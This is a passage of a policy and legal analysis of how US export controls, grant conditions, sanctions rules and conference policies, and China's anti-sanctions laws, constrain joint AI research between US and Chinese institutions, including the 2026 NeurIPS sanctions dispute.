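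BIS could easily bring back the weights control by reissuing the text it removed in November, and it could lower the computing threshold at the same time to cover smaller models. It can also require a license for a particular export by writing to a company or university instead of publishing a rule, so others might not learn of the restriction for weeks.

The most drastic step would be to narrow the exclusions for published information and fundamental research. Both are in regulations, not in the 2018 Act, so BIS could rewrite them. President Reagan directed in 1985 that fundamental research should remain unrestricted unless the government classifies it, but a President can withdraw that directive. Restricting published papers would invite a strong First Amendment challenge and would be hard to enforce once the papers were online. BIS would be more likely to withdraw the protection for unpublished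 drafts and data that researchers send to co-authors in China. Researchers would then need a license to share a joint paper with those co-authors while writing it, but not after publishing it.

The 2018 Act lets BIS control items and US persons' support for particular military, intelligence and weapons activities, but not contact itself. BIS therefore could not use it to stop a friendly email, a discussion of published work or a payment for computing time. The government would need another law to stop those, such as IEEPA for the payment or, after a declaration of war, the 1917 Act for the email.

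## Shared funding and the conditions on research money

A funder can discourage contact that export controls allow by refusing to support any project that involves it. A researcher who breaks a funding condition usually risks losing the grant rather than going to prison. The contact stays legal, and someone who finds other funding may continue it. Other funding is hard to find for most US laboratories, because the federal government pays for more than half of the research at American universities.

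### NASA and the Wolf Amendment

Representative Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, wrote the best-known condition of this kind into a 2011 spending law. UC Riverside's *NASA Restrictions* quotes the text of the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA from using its funds to work with China or Chinese-owned companies "bilaterally in any way" unless a law specifically authorizes it. The ban also applies to the White House science office. Congress must keep renewing it in spending laws, and last did so in January 2026. A bill summarized in PolicyRisk's *Frank Wolf Space Security Act* would make it a stand-alone law.

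NASA can make an exception if, after consulting the FBI, it certifies that the activity poses no risk of giving China information with security or economic implications, and that it will not involve knowing contact with officials whom the United States has found directly responsible for human rights violations. NASA must also notify Congress's appropriations committees at least 30 days in advance. The statute makes NASA responsible for the certification, although *Stop letting China exploit NASA research*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, describes the FBI as the certifier.

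In late 2023, NASA used this route to let the scientists it funds apply for Moon samples from China's Chang'e-5 mission. But an analysis cited in Zhang's *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (American Institute of Physics, 2026) found that the paperwork "heavily discourages" NASA's leaders from proposing joint projects. It is unclear how often anyone asks for an exception. In February 2026, two congressional chairmen had to ask the FBI how many requests it had received since fiscal 2015, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress investigates NASA over funding 'bilateral collaboration' with CCP*.

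Officials have sometimes applied the ban too broadly. In 2013 a NASA center in California barred Chinese citizens from a conference on planets outside the solar system, and several American astronomers refused to attend. Wolf told NASA that his amendment did not require the exclusion, and the agency reversed its decision.

Universities have turned the ban into detailed rules for their staff. Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates* tells NASA-funded researchers not to share project data directly with anyone at a Chinese university, even if no money goes to China. The ban depends on affiliation, so a Chinese doctoral student at Northwestern may work on a NASA project, but an American with a post at a Chinese university may not. The ban covers papers whose authors come only from the United States and China, but a paper that also has authors from a third country generally counts as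 multilateral and is allowed.

The US researcher in the joint project could not use NASA funding to write a paper with only the Beijing partner, but could probably use it to write one with the partner and a colleague in Singapore. This distinction makes little sense as a way to keep information from China, since the partner would learn the same things either way.

NASA can refuse to cover the costs of prohibited work, end the award, or refer the university for debarment from federal funding, according to Case Western Reserve University's *NASA Restrictions on Bilateral Activities with China*. When universities apply for a grant, they certify that they will comply with the ban, so a violation could also lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages. NASA has reportedly warned some grantees of such lawsuits. The agency denied changing its interpretation of the ban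 (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration*).

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has restricted some contact without a comparable law. Parts of the agency privately told grantees to ask permission before publishing with anyone at a foreign institution, even if all the work took place in the United States, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *US Researchers Face New Limits On Publishing With Foreign Collaborators*. One NIH institute asked research centers to promise that their scientists would not work again with the foreign co-authors of papers it had flagged, Rock-Torcivia reported.

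### A proposed condition on every federal grant

On May 29, 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget proposed a government-wide condition on federal grants. Section 200.220 of its *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) would bar recipients from spending federal money on any "bilateral or multilateral collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" with a covered foreign country or entity.

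A covered country is one that federal law designates as a foreign adversary or a "country of particular concern," or one subject to sanctions or restrictions related to national security, defense or intelligence. China qualifies because Commerce Department rules name it as a foreign adversary. Cole Donovan, a former White House and State Department official, told Zhang that the language on restrictions might even cover US allies, since the Biden administration had placed semiconductor export restrictions on 17 European Union countries.

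An entity is covered if a covered country owns or controls it, if it acts for such a country, or if it is affiliated with that country's military, intelligence or security services. It is also covered if certain federal lists identify it as an "entity of particular concern." If the Beijing institute is state-run, it would be covered. A private Chinese start-up with no state owner, military ties or listing might not be, and neither would a Chinese citizen whose only employer is a US university.

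The ban would apply to research costs, technical assistance, travel, and the collaboration's overhead, such as buildings and administration. In the joint project, the US researcher could not use a federal grant to fly to Singapore or to pay a student who tests the partner's code. Even an hour spent emailing the partner could violate the condition if a federal grant paid for it. Another part of the proposal would bar the use of grants for journals' publication fees unless a statute required the payment or the agency approved it in advance.

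An agency could allow an exception if a statute expressly authorized it, or if the agency's head or a designee found that the activity posed no risk to national security and was in the national interest. During a war, few officials would sign such a finding for a project with a Beijing institute.

Lawyers at Dorsey & Whitney describe the proposal as expanding the Wolf Amendment to all federal awards. Zhang sees little similarity between the two, except that both restrict international collaboration. The table shows the main differences.

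| | Wolf Amendment | Proposed section 200.220 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign partners | China and Chinese-owned companies | All covered countries and entities |
| Type of work | Bilateral only | Bilateral and multilateral |
| Money | Spending by NASA and certain White House offices | Grants and similar awards across the government |
| Exceptions | NASA certifies after consulting the FBI and notifies Congress | Agency head or delegate decides |
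| Legal basis | Spending law that Congress renews | Regulation that stays in force until OMB changes it |

Zhang is right that these differences are large, and the inclusion of multilateral work may matter most. Adding a colleague from Singapore to the joint paper would no longer help. A federally funded scientist might also have to stay out of a large international AI safety study because one participant worked at a Chinese state university. Stand Up for Science, an advocacy group, made a similar argument about physics, where a collaboration can have more than a thousand members. The group argued that it is unrealistic to expect the other countries to withdraw because the United States objects to one participant.

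The group also argued that the condition would "disqualify" federally funded work from the fundamental research exclusion in the export rules. That seems too strong, since research under a specific security control can still qualify if the researchers obey the control and remain free to publish. A laboratory that violated the new condition would be at greater risk of losing the exclusion.

OMB cites the Wolf Amendment as a model and argues that a uniform rule would reduce security risks at every agency. A university challenging the rule could reply that Congress limited the Wolf Amendment to a few agencies and that OMB has no power to extend it to the rest.

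### Where the proposal stands

The whole proposal, which would also give political appointees more control over grants, drew about 497,000 public comments, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *The Year-End Pile-Up*. That total doesn't show how many people objected to section 200.220 in particular. OMB had wanted the rule to take effect by October 1, but section 157 of a temporary spending law stops OMB from issuing it, or a substantially similar rule, through December 11, 2026. The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House passed it 370 to 48, and President Trump signed it on September 2, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026).

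The National Science Foundation, a major funder of university computer science, removed from its draft grant guidance the provisions that rested only on OMB's proposal. Other agencies are still writing parts of the proposal into their policies, according to the American Institute of Biological Sciences. The institute has asked Congress to make clear that the block applies to these agencies as well as to OMB, so the current wording may not cover them.

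As of December 7, OMB had not said publicly what it would do next. According to Rosenberg's *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (2026), Senate leaders were preparing a large package to fund the government into early 2027, while House leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill. Senator Susan Collins and some House Democrats supported extending the block on the OMB rule, but *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, an appeal to researchers, warned that none of the proposed funding bills contained the block.

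The block expires with the temporary spending law, even if the government shuts down. OMB could then publish a final rule as soon as it finished reviewing the comments. The rule would normally take effect at least 30 days after publication, so mid-January 2027 is the earliest likely date.

### The security case and the scientists' reply

The case for these limits rests largely on congressional reviews of published papers. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026) reports that the committee found hundreds of NASA-supported papers that may have violated the Wolf Amendment. Some of the papers involved institutions connected to China's defense industry. According to Ropes & Gray's *US House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026), the committee's report was especially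 critical of universities, which it accused of neither verifying nor enforcing the conditions on their grants. An earlier House report counted about 4,350 federally supported papers that involved research relationships with China.

One example from the House Select Committee on China is a Stanford professor who co-wrote at least 58 papers that acknowledged Energy Department support. The committee's *Chairman Moolenaar, Chairman Grassley Alert NASA, FBI to CCP-Linked Research Collaboration* reports that 31 of these papers involved a research center that the committee links to the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics. The academy develops China's nuclear weapons and has been on the Entity List since 1997. The committee has questioned whether the professor's NASA-supported work broke the Wolf Amendment, but it has not proved a violation.

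Congress can reasonably ask why taxpayers should support research with a nuclear weapons developer. But counting papers measures harm poorly, because any Chinese laboratory can read a published paper, whether or not the paper has a Chinese co-author. The greater risk comes from what collaborators share privately, such as unpublished data and practical advice, which these counts do not measure.

Scientists reply that the limits also damage American research. Britta Glennon, who studies scientific collaboration at the University of Pennsylvania, told Rock-Torcivia that losing a collaborator "permanently hurts" a researcher's productivity. A study from the same university found that ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States had become less productive because of US-China tensions.

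A narrower condition could address much of the security concern with less harm to research. Congress could bar federal funding for work with military-linked institutions but allow it for civilian AI safety research that the team intends to publish. Under Section 200.220, officials would have to make that distinction one exception at a time.

### Bills that go further

OMB's proposal is easier to defend under the First Amendment because it would leave researchers free to work with China using private money. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may choose which activities a grant program pays for, but may not use the grant to control speech outside the program. OMB relies on this distinction to defend other parts of its proposal.

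The SAFE Research Act, which Representative John Moolenaar introduced in 2025, would have been harder to defend. It would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had collaborated in the previous five years with people or institutions tied to China or certain other adversaries. Collaboration included writing a paper together, so a researcher could have lost future grants over a privately funded paper that was legal when they wrote it. The House added the measure to its annual defense bill in September 2025. Hundreds of academics objected, and negotiators left it out of the final law that December.

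Moolenaar proposed a different version in May 2026. According to Zhang, this bill would bar researchers from working with any organization on US restricted-entity lists while they hold a federal grant. The joint project could continue at first, because the Beijing institute is not on any of these lists. If the Commerce Department added the institute to the Entity List, the US researcher might have to choose between the project and the laboratory's federal grants, even though the listing itself does not forbid joint research.

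Senator Josh Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act*, introduced in January 2025, would ban AI imports from China and AI exports to it, and bar US persons from doing AI research in China or with a broad class of Chinese institutions. Violators could be fined up to $1 million for individuals and $100 million for organizations, and could lose federal grants and contracts. Import and export violations could also lead to up to 20 years in prison. The bill was referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee and does not appear to have advanced.

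Any of these bills that has not become law by January 3, 2027, will expire with the current Congress. Their sponsors could reintroduce them, and a war over Taiwan would make them much easier to pass.

One funding rule, titled "Never contract with the enemy," already applies specifically to wartime. It covers awards of more than $50,000 for work done abroad in support of an operation in which US forces are fighting. An AI safety study would very rarely meet those conditions.

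### The rule on bulk personal data

Even a privately funded project can face federal limits if it uses data about Americans. The Justice Department's 2025 rule on sensitive personal data covers, for example, genetic data on more than 100 people, health or financial data on more than 10,000, and certain combinations of personal identifiers for more than 100,000. The rule still applies if people's names are removed.

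A US laboratory may not sell or license such data to a Chinese institute. If the laboratory pays the institute for a service that gives the institute access to the data, the laboratory must meet federal security requirements. The laboratory may not give the institute access to bulk genetic data even under such an agreement.

The Justice Department says the rule generally does not restrict research partnerships in which nobody gives money or anything else of value for the data. Work under a federal grant or contract is exempt, as is some clinical research regulated by the Food and Drug Administration. A federal grant could therefore free a project from the data rule, but OMB's condition in section 200.220 would forbid the researcher to spend that grant on the collaboration.

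Many tests of AI models use invented prompts, so they involve no personal data. Real conversations between users and a chatbot are riskier, because people often discuss their health or money. If the laboratory paid the Beijing institute to analyze a large set of them, the payment could bring the project under the rule. Model weights could raise a similar problem. In one of the rule's examples, a chatbot can reproduce the health data used to train it, and licensing access to the chatbot can count as providing that data. Violating the rule carries the same penalties as other IEEPA violations.

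### One payment to Beijing

Suppose a US foundation gives $50,000 to the US university for the joint project, and the university uses it to pay the Beijing institute's computing costs. The institute is on no US list. Under today's rules, the payment would go through six steps:

1. *The foundation makes the grant.* If it funded a foreign body directly, US tax law would usually require it to establish that the body was equivalent to a US charity or to monitor the spending closely. It can usually avoid this by giving the money to the university, as long as the university really chooses and supervises its foreign partner.
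2. *The university checks the institute and its bank against US lists.* An Entity List match would not prohibit the payment, but the university would have to check any technology it planned to send.
3. *The university separates the grant from federal money.* Under section 200.220, it would also need to show that no federal grant paid for the researcher's time or overhead on the project.
4. *The university and the institute sign an agreement.* It specifies what the money is for and keeps bulk data about Americans out of the project.
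5. *The university's bank checks the payment and sends it.* The dollars usually pass through a US bank where the Chinese bank, or another bank acting for it, has an account.
6. *The Chinese bank pays the institute.* It may ask for the agreement before converting the dollars into yuan.

Chinese law gives the foundation another reason to pay through the university. A law that took effect in 2017 generally bars overseas nonprofits from funding activities in mainland China unless they have registered an office there or filed for a temporary activity. Separate rules cover exchanges between universities and scientific research institutes.

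If OFAC blocked the institute, the university should discover this at step 2 and stop. If the university missed the new listing and ordered the payment anyway, its bank would normally stop the transfer at step 5, before the money left the United States. Banks use software to compare the names in a payment order with the SDN List. After confirming a match, the bank would have to freeze the $50,000.

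The transfer would also stop at step 5 if OFAC had blocked the Chinese bank but not the institute. In that case, the university could legally pay the institute through another bank. If a blocked company owned the institute but the institute itself was unlisted, the software might miss it and the money could reach Beijing. The university would still have violated the sanctions.

A specific license from OFAC would make the payment legal, and the bank would probably ask to see it. The bank could still refuse to send the money, because the license would not require it to.

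## How conferences and journals apply sanctions rules

Conferences and journals often turn away work that the law would let them accept. Lawyers call this over-compliance, a term that also covers a bank refusing a licensed payment.

### Why private bodies forbid more than the law does

Almost all of a US publisher's legal risk comes from publishing papers rather than rejecting them. OFAC can fine a publisher for an honest mistake, but it does not fine anyone for rejecting a paper that was legal to publish. IEEPA also protects those who refuse in good faith.

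Unclear guidance makes refusal more attractive. OFAC's 2004 letter to the IEEE, the engineering society at the center of the editing dispute, allowed reviewers to make comments that appear to require a license under OFAC's 2016 guidance. When a conference asks a lawyer for a safe answer, the lawyer will usually choose the stricter reading.

Conferences also depend on banks and insurers, which have similar reasons to be cautious. A bank earns a small fee on a transfer but risks a large fine if the transfer violates sanctions. Many insurance policies exclude claims that the insurer could not pay without violating sanctions, so a conference's volunteer board may doubt that it would be covered if it made a mistake.

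A conference gains almost nothing by accepting a legally risky paper. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of the 21,575 papers it received in 2025, according to KrASIA, so rejecting a few more for legal reasons would barely affect the program. Individual researchers make similar calculations. "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side," a computer science professor at a US public university told The Wire China.

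### The IEEE and Huawei's reviewers

BIS added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019. Later that month the IEEE told its journal editors to stop using Huawei employees as reviewers or editors. Huawei's staff could still submit papers and attend conferences. The IEEE was worried that sending an unpublished manuscript to a Huawei reviewer might count as exporting technology to a listed company.

The export rules already excluded manuscripts under review from their controls, but the IEEE imposed the ban before asking the Commerce Department about it. The China Computer Federation, China's main professional society for computer scientists, suspended cooperation with the IEEE's communications society. The IEEE lifted the ban on June 2, four days after it became public. It said that the department had clarified the rules and that the ban had been meant only to protect IEEE volunteers and members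 from legal risk.

The clarification concerned export controls and did not bind OFAC. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis written for AI practitioners, notes that OFAC had not given a similar answer about peer review when the next dispute began.

### The NeurIPS handbook

The foundation that runs NeurIPS is a nonprofit registered in California. In its handbook for the 2026 conference, it wrote that US law prohibited it from providing services, "which includes peer review, editing, and publishing," to individuals representing sanctioned institutions. It said it was therefore "unable to accept or publish submissions from these institutions."

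The handbook linked to OFAC's general search tool, which covers the SDN List and several lists with milder restrictions, including one that limits investment in Chinese military-industrial companies. Anyone who followed the link would have concluded that NeurIPS was barring Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC, and AI companies such as SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk. The Standard reported that Huawei had previously sponsored the conference.

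The tool does not cover the Entity List, so a search would not have found an organization that was only on that list, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. But the handbook also mentioned "trade restrictions," which could have worried the academy's researchers.

News coverage added to the confusion. Yicai Global (2026) wrote that NeurIPS had excluded institutions on the "entity list." An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) wrongly described Huawei and SenseTime as being on the SDN List.

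Reports also differ on the order of events. The table follows the organizations' own statements where possible.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 23 | NeurIPS publishes the handbook |
| March 25 | The CCF calls for a boycott |
| March 26 | The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) condemns the policy; NeurIPS posts a vague first reply on X |
| March 27 | CAST withdraws funding and recognition; NeurIPS corrects the policy and apologizes |

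*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* dates CAST's funding decision to March 26, but CAST's *Statement* (2026) is dated March 27. CAST had made a separate, angrier statement the day before, accusing NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges," as quoted in Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026). Baptista reported for Reuters that the NeurIPS correction came soon after CAST's funding decision.

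### The Chinese response

The CCF asked Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS 2026 or serve as reviewers or area chairs, the senior volunteers who oversee reviewing. Caixin reported that two Tencent researchers declined senior roles. Some researchers outside China also declined. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review for a conference with what she called "an absurd policy," according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

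CAST, China's largest federation of science and technology professionals, stopped accepting applications to fund attendance at NeurIPS 2026. It redirected the money to Chinese conferences and to international ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars." It also stopped counting NeurIPS 2026 papers as "representative achievements" in applications for its own projects. CAST would still accept the papers' academic influence if China's national societies evaluated them, and it did not tell universities in its statement how to treat the papers in promotions.

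Both measures threatened a conference that runs on volunteer labor, though neither was a government order. NeurIPS had more than 20,000 reviewers and 1,600 area chairs in 2025, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*. Over-compliance usually has no immediate downside, but the boycott created one. It is uncertain how much this contributed to the reversal, because researchers elsewhere were also protesting and NeurIPS blamed an internal error.

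### The correction and the current policy

In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) said that a miscommunication with its lawyers had led it to link to a tool covering more restrictions than it had to follow. It wrote that "there was never an intention to restrict participation beyond our mandatory compliance obligations." It described the corrected policy as consistent with those of the IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), both large publishers of computer science research. The apology was still on the conference's website on November 30.

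NeurIPS's current policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, bars submissions from SDNs and from anyone NeurIPS "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN." It expressly allows institutions the US government has categorized as "Non-SDN," which would include Huawei and SenseTime. The policy also incorrectly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury.

The word "affiliated" still covers more people than the law does, because blocking a company does not automatically block its employees or consultants. Suppose a professor at an unlisted university consults for a blocked company one day a week and writes a paper as part of the university job. OFAC's rules would not normally stop NeurIPS from reviewing that paper, but NeurIPS could reject it under its own policy. NeurIPS would probably know about the consulting, because its author handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) requires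 authors to list all affiliations, including part-time consulting, so that NeurIPS can check for conflicts of interest.

### Chinese participation afterward

CAST kept its measures in place after the apology. In April a former area chair told The Wire China that many Chinese colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Chinese scientific bodies, including CAST, were also asking the organizers of domestic AI conferences how to make them more competitive.

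The boycott was far from complete, and the NeurIPS 2026 organizing committee included people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. The conference opened in Sydney on December 6, with smaller venues in Atlanta and Paris. Liu Tieyan, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, was due to speak on December 8. Liu is the first scholar working at a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main venue, according to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026).

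One of the runners-up for best paper was a US–Chinese collaboration. 网易's *刚刚，NeurIPS 2026最佳论文出炉！* (2026) lists the authors' institutions as the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data and the University of Southern California. The paper is a theoretical study of how well a model that compresses data imperfectly can make predictions.

A few prominent researchers are too small a sample to show whether the total number of Chinese papers fell. IJCAI, a long-running general AI conference, gives some indication of how much official disapproval matters. 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reports that the conference received more than 4,000 Chinese submissions in 2026, over 60 percent of its total, although the CCF had downgraded it from class A to class B. The comparison is loose, because IJCAI's deadline was in January and a lower ranking is much milder than a boycott. Visas were a bigger obstacle than the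 downgrade. A senior organizer said German officials in Guangzhou had refused many applicants, and the reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants in Bremen than the 669 who had registered.

### Is peer review a banned service?

NeurIPS still describes peer review, editing and publishing as services that it is "strictly prohibited" from providing to a Specially Designated National (SDN). No court has decided whether peer review is a prohibited service, and the law may treat the three activities differently.

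The claim is weakest for *publishing*, because a finished paper is a clear example of the informational materials that IEEPA exempts.

Peer review is harder to classify. Under OFAC's 2016 guidance, NeurIPS could review a blocked institute's paper without a license if it kept the reviewers' comments from the authors. This would be awkward, because NeurIPS normally shares reviews with authors and gives them an extra page for the final version, but less restrictive than a complete ban.

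NeurIPS has its strongest argument on editing, because OFAC excludes "substantive" changes to a work from the exemption. But authors prepare their own final versions, so the conference makes few such changes.

Lawyers for a blocked institute could go further and argue that comments are part of publishing, as Representative Berman did in 2004. The Beirut conference letter would help them only a little, because OFAC relied partly on the absence of specialized assistance, and a detailed technical review looks a lot like such assistance.

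NeurIPS has some reason to keep one simple rule. OFAC does not apply the exemptions to people blocked under its main counterterrorism order, so an accurate policy would have to treat some SDNs differently from others. Volunteers can't easily do that for thousands of papers. Still, NeurIPS presents an unsettled question as settled. It could ask OFAC for written guidance, much as the IEEE asked the Commerce Department in 2019. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should at least say whether it had sought an exemption.

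### If OFAC blocked China's major universities

If OFAC added Tsinghua, Peking University and similar institutions to the SDN List, NeurIPS could no longer take registration fees from them or pay their travel costs, and it would have to freeze any money it held for them. It would also need a license to send reviewers' comments to their authors, at least on OFAC's current reading. Under its own policy, NeurIPS would go further and reject every paper with an author affiliated with one of these universities.

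A sanctions listing during peer review would be especially disruptive. In 2026, authors submitted papers to NeurIPS in May and received reviews in July. NeurIPS does not let authors add or remove names after the submission deadline. If OFAC blocked Tsinghua in August, a Berkeley laboratory with one Tsinghua co-author could lose the whole paper, unless NeurIPS relaxed that rule.

Blocking a university would also disrupt peer review, because a US organization may not receive services from a blocked university. If Tsinghua were blocked, a professor there who reviewed papers in a personal capacity would probably not be providing the university's services, but NeurIPS would have to decide whether to take the risk for each such reviewer.

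Estimates of the number of papers at stake vary widely. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* puts mainland institutions' share of accepted papers at 12 to 15 percent, which would have meant roughly 630 to 800 papers in 2025. That looks low given the Carnegie Endowment's finding that 41 percent of NeurIPS 2025 authors work in China, even allowing for those who work for companies. The ACM would have more papers at stake, since its director told The Wire China that corresponding authors based in China wrote 40 percent of its 40,000 articles in 2025, or about 16,000.

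No conference could ask for a separate license for each of these papers. It would need a general license like OFAC's publishing license for Iran. NeurIPS, the IEEE and the ACM would all need the same permission, so they could draft a joint request before a crisis.

### Would moving abroad help?

During the March dispute, some researchers suggested moving the NeurIPS Foundation out of US jurisdiction. Holding the conference abroad does not exempt the organizer from US sanctions rules. The main venue in 2026 was in Sydney, but the organizer was still a US person and had to obey OFAC.

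If the organizers set up a new foundation in Switzerland, it would not be a US person and could accept a paper from a blocked Chinese university, as long as Swiss law allowed it. But American reviewers, area chairs and board members would remain US persons wherever they lived, and so would a US company that hosted the submission website. IEEPA also makes it illegal for anyone to cause a violation, so the foundation could face penalties if it assigned a blocked university's paper to a reviewer in California. OFAC might also be able to block the foundation itself, if the order covered those who give material support to blocked bodies.

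The organization behind RISC-V, an open standard for designing computer chips, reincorporated in Switzerland in 2020 because its members feared political disruption. But in 2023 several members of Congress still urged the Biden administration to restrict Americans' work on RISC-V with Chinese companies.

A foreign conference could try letting only non-Americans handle papers from blocked universities. It would also have to keep those papers away from US banks and contractors. Chinese researchers could then continue to publish there, but their American colleagues could not help review or improve their work. The arrangement might fail if Switzerland or the host country joined the sanctions.

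## China's laws against complying with foreign sanctions

A US university that cancels a project with a Chinese institute because of sanctions takes little legal risk in the US, even if US law did not require the cancellation, but the cancellation can be illegal in China. Since 2021, China has adopted a law and several sets of regulations that let ministries punish foreigners who help impose sanctions on China and let Chinese institutes sue those who carry out the sanctions.

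### The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law

China's legislature passed the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law on June 10, 2021, and it took effect the same day. The official text, *中华人民共和国反外国制裁法* (National People's Congress Standing Committee, 2021), allows China to respond when a foreign state violates international law, takes "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens or organizations, and interferes in China's internal affairs. The law does not define a discriminatory measure, but Beijing would almost certainly consider a US order blocking Chinese universities to be one.

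Ministries may list anyone who directly or indirectly took part in drafting, deciding on or carrying out such a measure. That could include a US professor who advised the Commerce Department on which Chinese laboratories to add to the Entity List. The ministries may also act against a listed person's spouse and immediate family, a listed organization's senior managers, and any organization that a listed person or body controls or helped set up or run.

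Article 15 lets China act even when there is no foreign sanction to respond to. It covers foreigners who carry out, assist or support acts that harm China's sovereignty, security or development interests. An early draft required "serious" harm, but the final text dropped that word. The drafters gave promoting or funding Taiwanese independence as an example. *China sanctions Paraguayan, Belizean ministers over Taiwan question* (Wang, 2026) reports that China used the law in October 2026 against a Paraguayan and a Belizean minister over their countries' ties with Taiwan. A US scientist who campaigned for Taiwan during a war could also be sanctioned under the law.

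The law's countermeasures allow ministries to refuse a listed person entry or expel them, freeze their property in China, and ban people and organizations in China from transactions or cooperation with them. The ministries may also take "other necessary measures." The draft would have banned only transactions, but legislators thought that too narrow and added cooperation, so the ban can cover research that involves no payment.

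Everyone in China must carry out these countermeasures. Article 12 separately forbids any organization or individual from carrying out, or helping to carry out, a foreign discriminatory measure against Chinese citizens or organizations. A Chinese institute harmed by a violation may sue in a Chinese court for compensation and an order to stop. Article 12 is not limited to defendants in China, so an institute could in principle sue a US conference that rejected its paper because of sanctions. Collecting damages would be difficult if the conference had no property in China.

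### Decree 803 and academic cooperation

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued detailed rules for the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in March 2025. Under Article 8 of *实施《中华人民共和国反外国制裁法》的规定* (2025), known as Decree 803, the cooperation a ministry can ban includes education, science and technology, trade, health and sport. The education and science ministries enforce such bans in their own fields.

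The decree also adds countermeasures. Ministries can freeze a listed organization's intellectual property, stop people from giving it data, cancel its staff's permits to work in China, and impose fines. If a person in China ignores a countermeasure, officials can restrict their trade in technology, exchange of data with other countries, or right to leave China. A Beijing researcher who lost the right to send data abroad would lose most foreign collaborations, including those with people China had not listed.

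If China listed the US university in the joint project and banned cooperation with it, the Beijing partner would have to stop exchanging code and model weights, withdraw from the joint paper and refuse the money for computing. Technical discussions by email or video would almost certainly count as cooperation too. A purely personal message probably would not, but the Chinese rules contain no equivalent of IEEPA's exemptions for personal communication and informational materials.

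It is less clear whether the ban applies to the meeting in Singapore. It covers organizations and individuals "within" China, so read literally it doesn't cover a partner who is already in Singapore. But the partner's institute would still be in China and would be taking a risk by approving the trip.

*MOFCOM Places the Responsible Business Alliance on China’s Countermeasure List* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, argues that training, working groups and sending data could all count as cooperation under the ban, paid or unpaid. It argues that the ban also binds foreigners in China, such as an American professor teaching in Shanghai. It sees some risk even in using a listed body's questionnaires and templates without contacting it. By the same reasoning, a Beijing laboratory might hesitate to use open-source testing software from a listed US university.

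A person in China who needs to work with a listed body in "special circumstances" can ask the ministry that imposed the ban for permission. The decree sets no deadline for a decision and does not specify which circumstances qualify.

### Decree 835 and "improper" foreign measures

Law firms disagree about when Decree 835 took effect. The State Council approved it on March 27, 2026, Premier Li Qiang signed it on April 7, and the government published it on April 13, according to *『中国反外国不当域外管轄条例』の公布・施行* (2026) by CISTEC, a Japanese trade-security body. The decree takes effect on the day of its promulgation, which White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* gives as April 7 and Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) gives as April 13. The difference has had no known practical effect,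 since the government first used the decree in May.

Decree 835 covers foreign laws and investigations that apply outside the foreign state's territory. The justice ministry, working with other agencies, decides whether such a measure is improper. It considers whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct it regulates, and whether the measure harms China or its citizens and organizations. It may also weigh "other factors." If the ministry announces that a measure is improper, no one may carry it out or help carry it out.

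A US order on how a California university spends its own money is clearly connected to the United States. China's justice ministry could more easily argue that the order is extraterritorial where it affects staff in Shanghai, or a Singapore university that dropped a Chinese partner to keep its US bank. Article 12 of the 2021 law does not require a measure to be extraterritorial, so it more directly threatens a US university that ends a project.

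The decree creates a "malicious entity list" for foreigners who promote or take part in improper measures. The possible penalties resemble those in Decree 803. Some English translations, including the one in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*, call it the "unreliable entity list," but that is a separate list that the commerce ministry has run since 2020. Two lawyers at the Chinese firm Global Law Office expect the malicious entity list to be used mainly against foreign politicians, think tanks, scholars and advisers, according to CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026). The decree doesn't limit the list to these groups, but if the lawyers are right, academics are at greater risk of being listed than companies are.

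Chinese citizens and organizations can ask the justice ministry for permission to comply with an improper foreign measure. They must explain why they need to comply and to what extent. If they comply without permission, officials can inspect their premises, copy documents, call them in for an interview and order them to stop.

The justice ministry can also issue a prohibition order, which bars a particular person or organization from carrying out the foreign measure. Anyone who disobeys can face fines, limits on trade and data transfers, and restrictions on entering, leaving or living in China. The decree sets no maximum fine. It creates no new crimes, but prosecutors can bring charges under other laws. The Global Law Office lawyers think the government can impose these penalties for following a foreign measure only after someone disobeys a prohibition order. A Chinese institute can sue without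 waiting for such an order.

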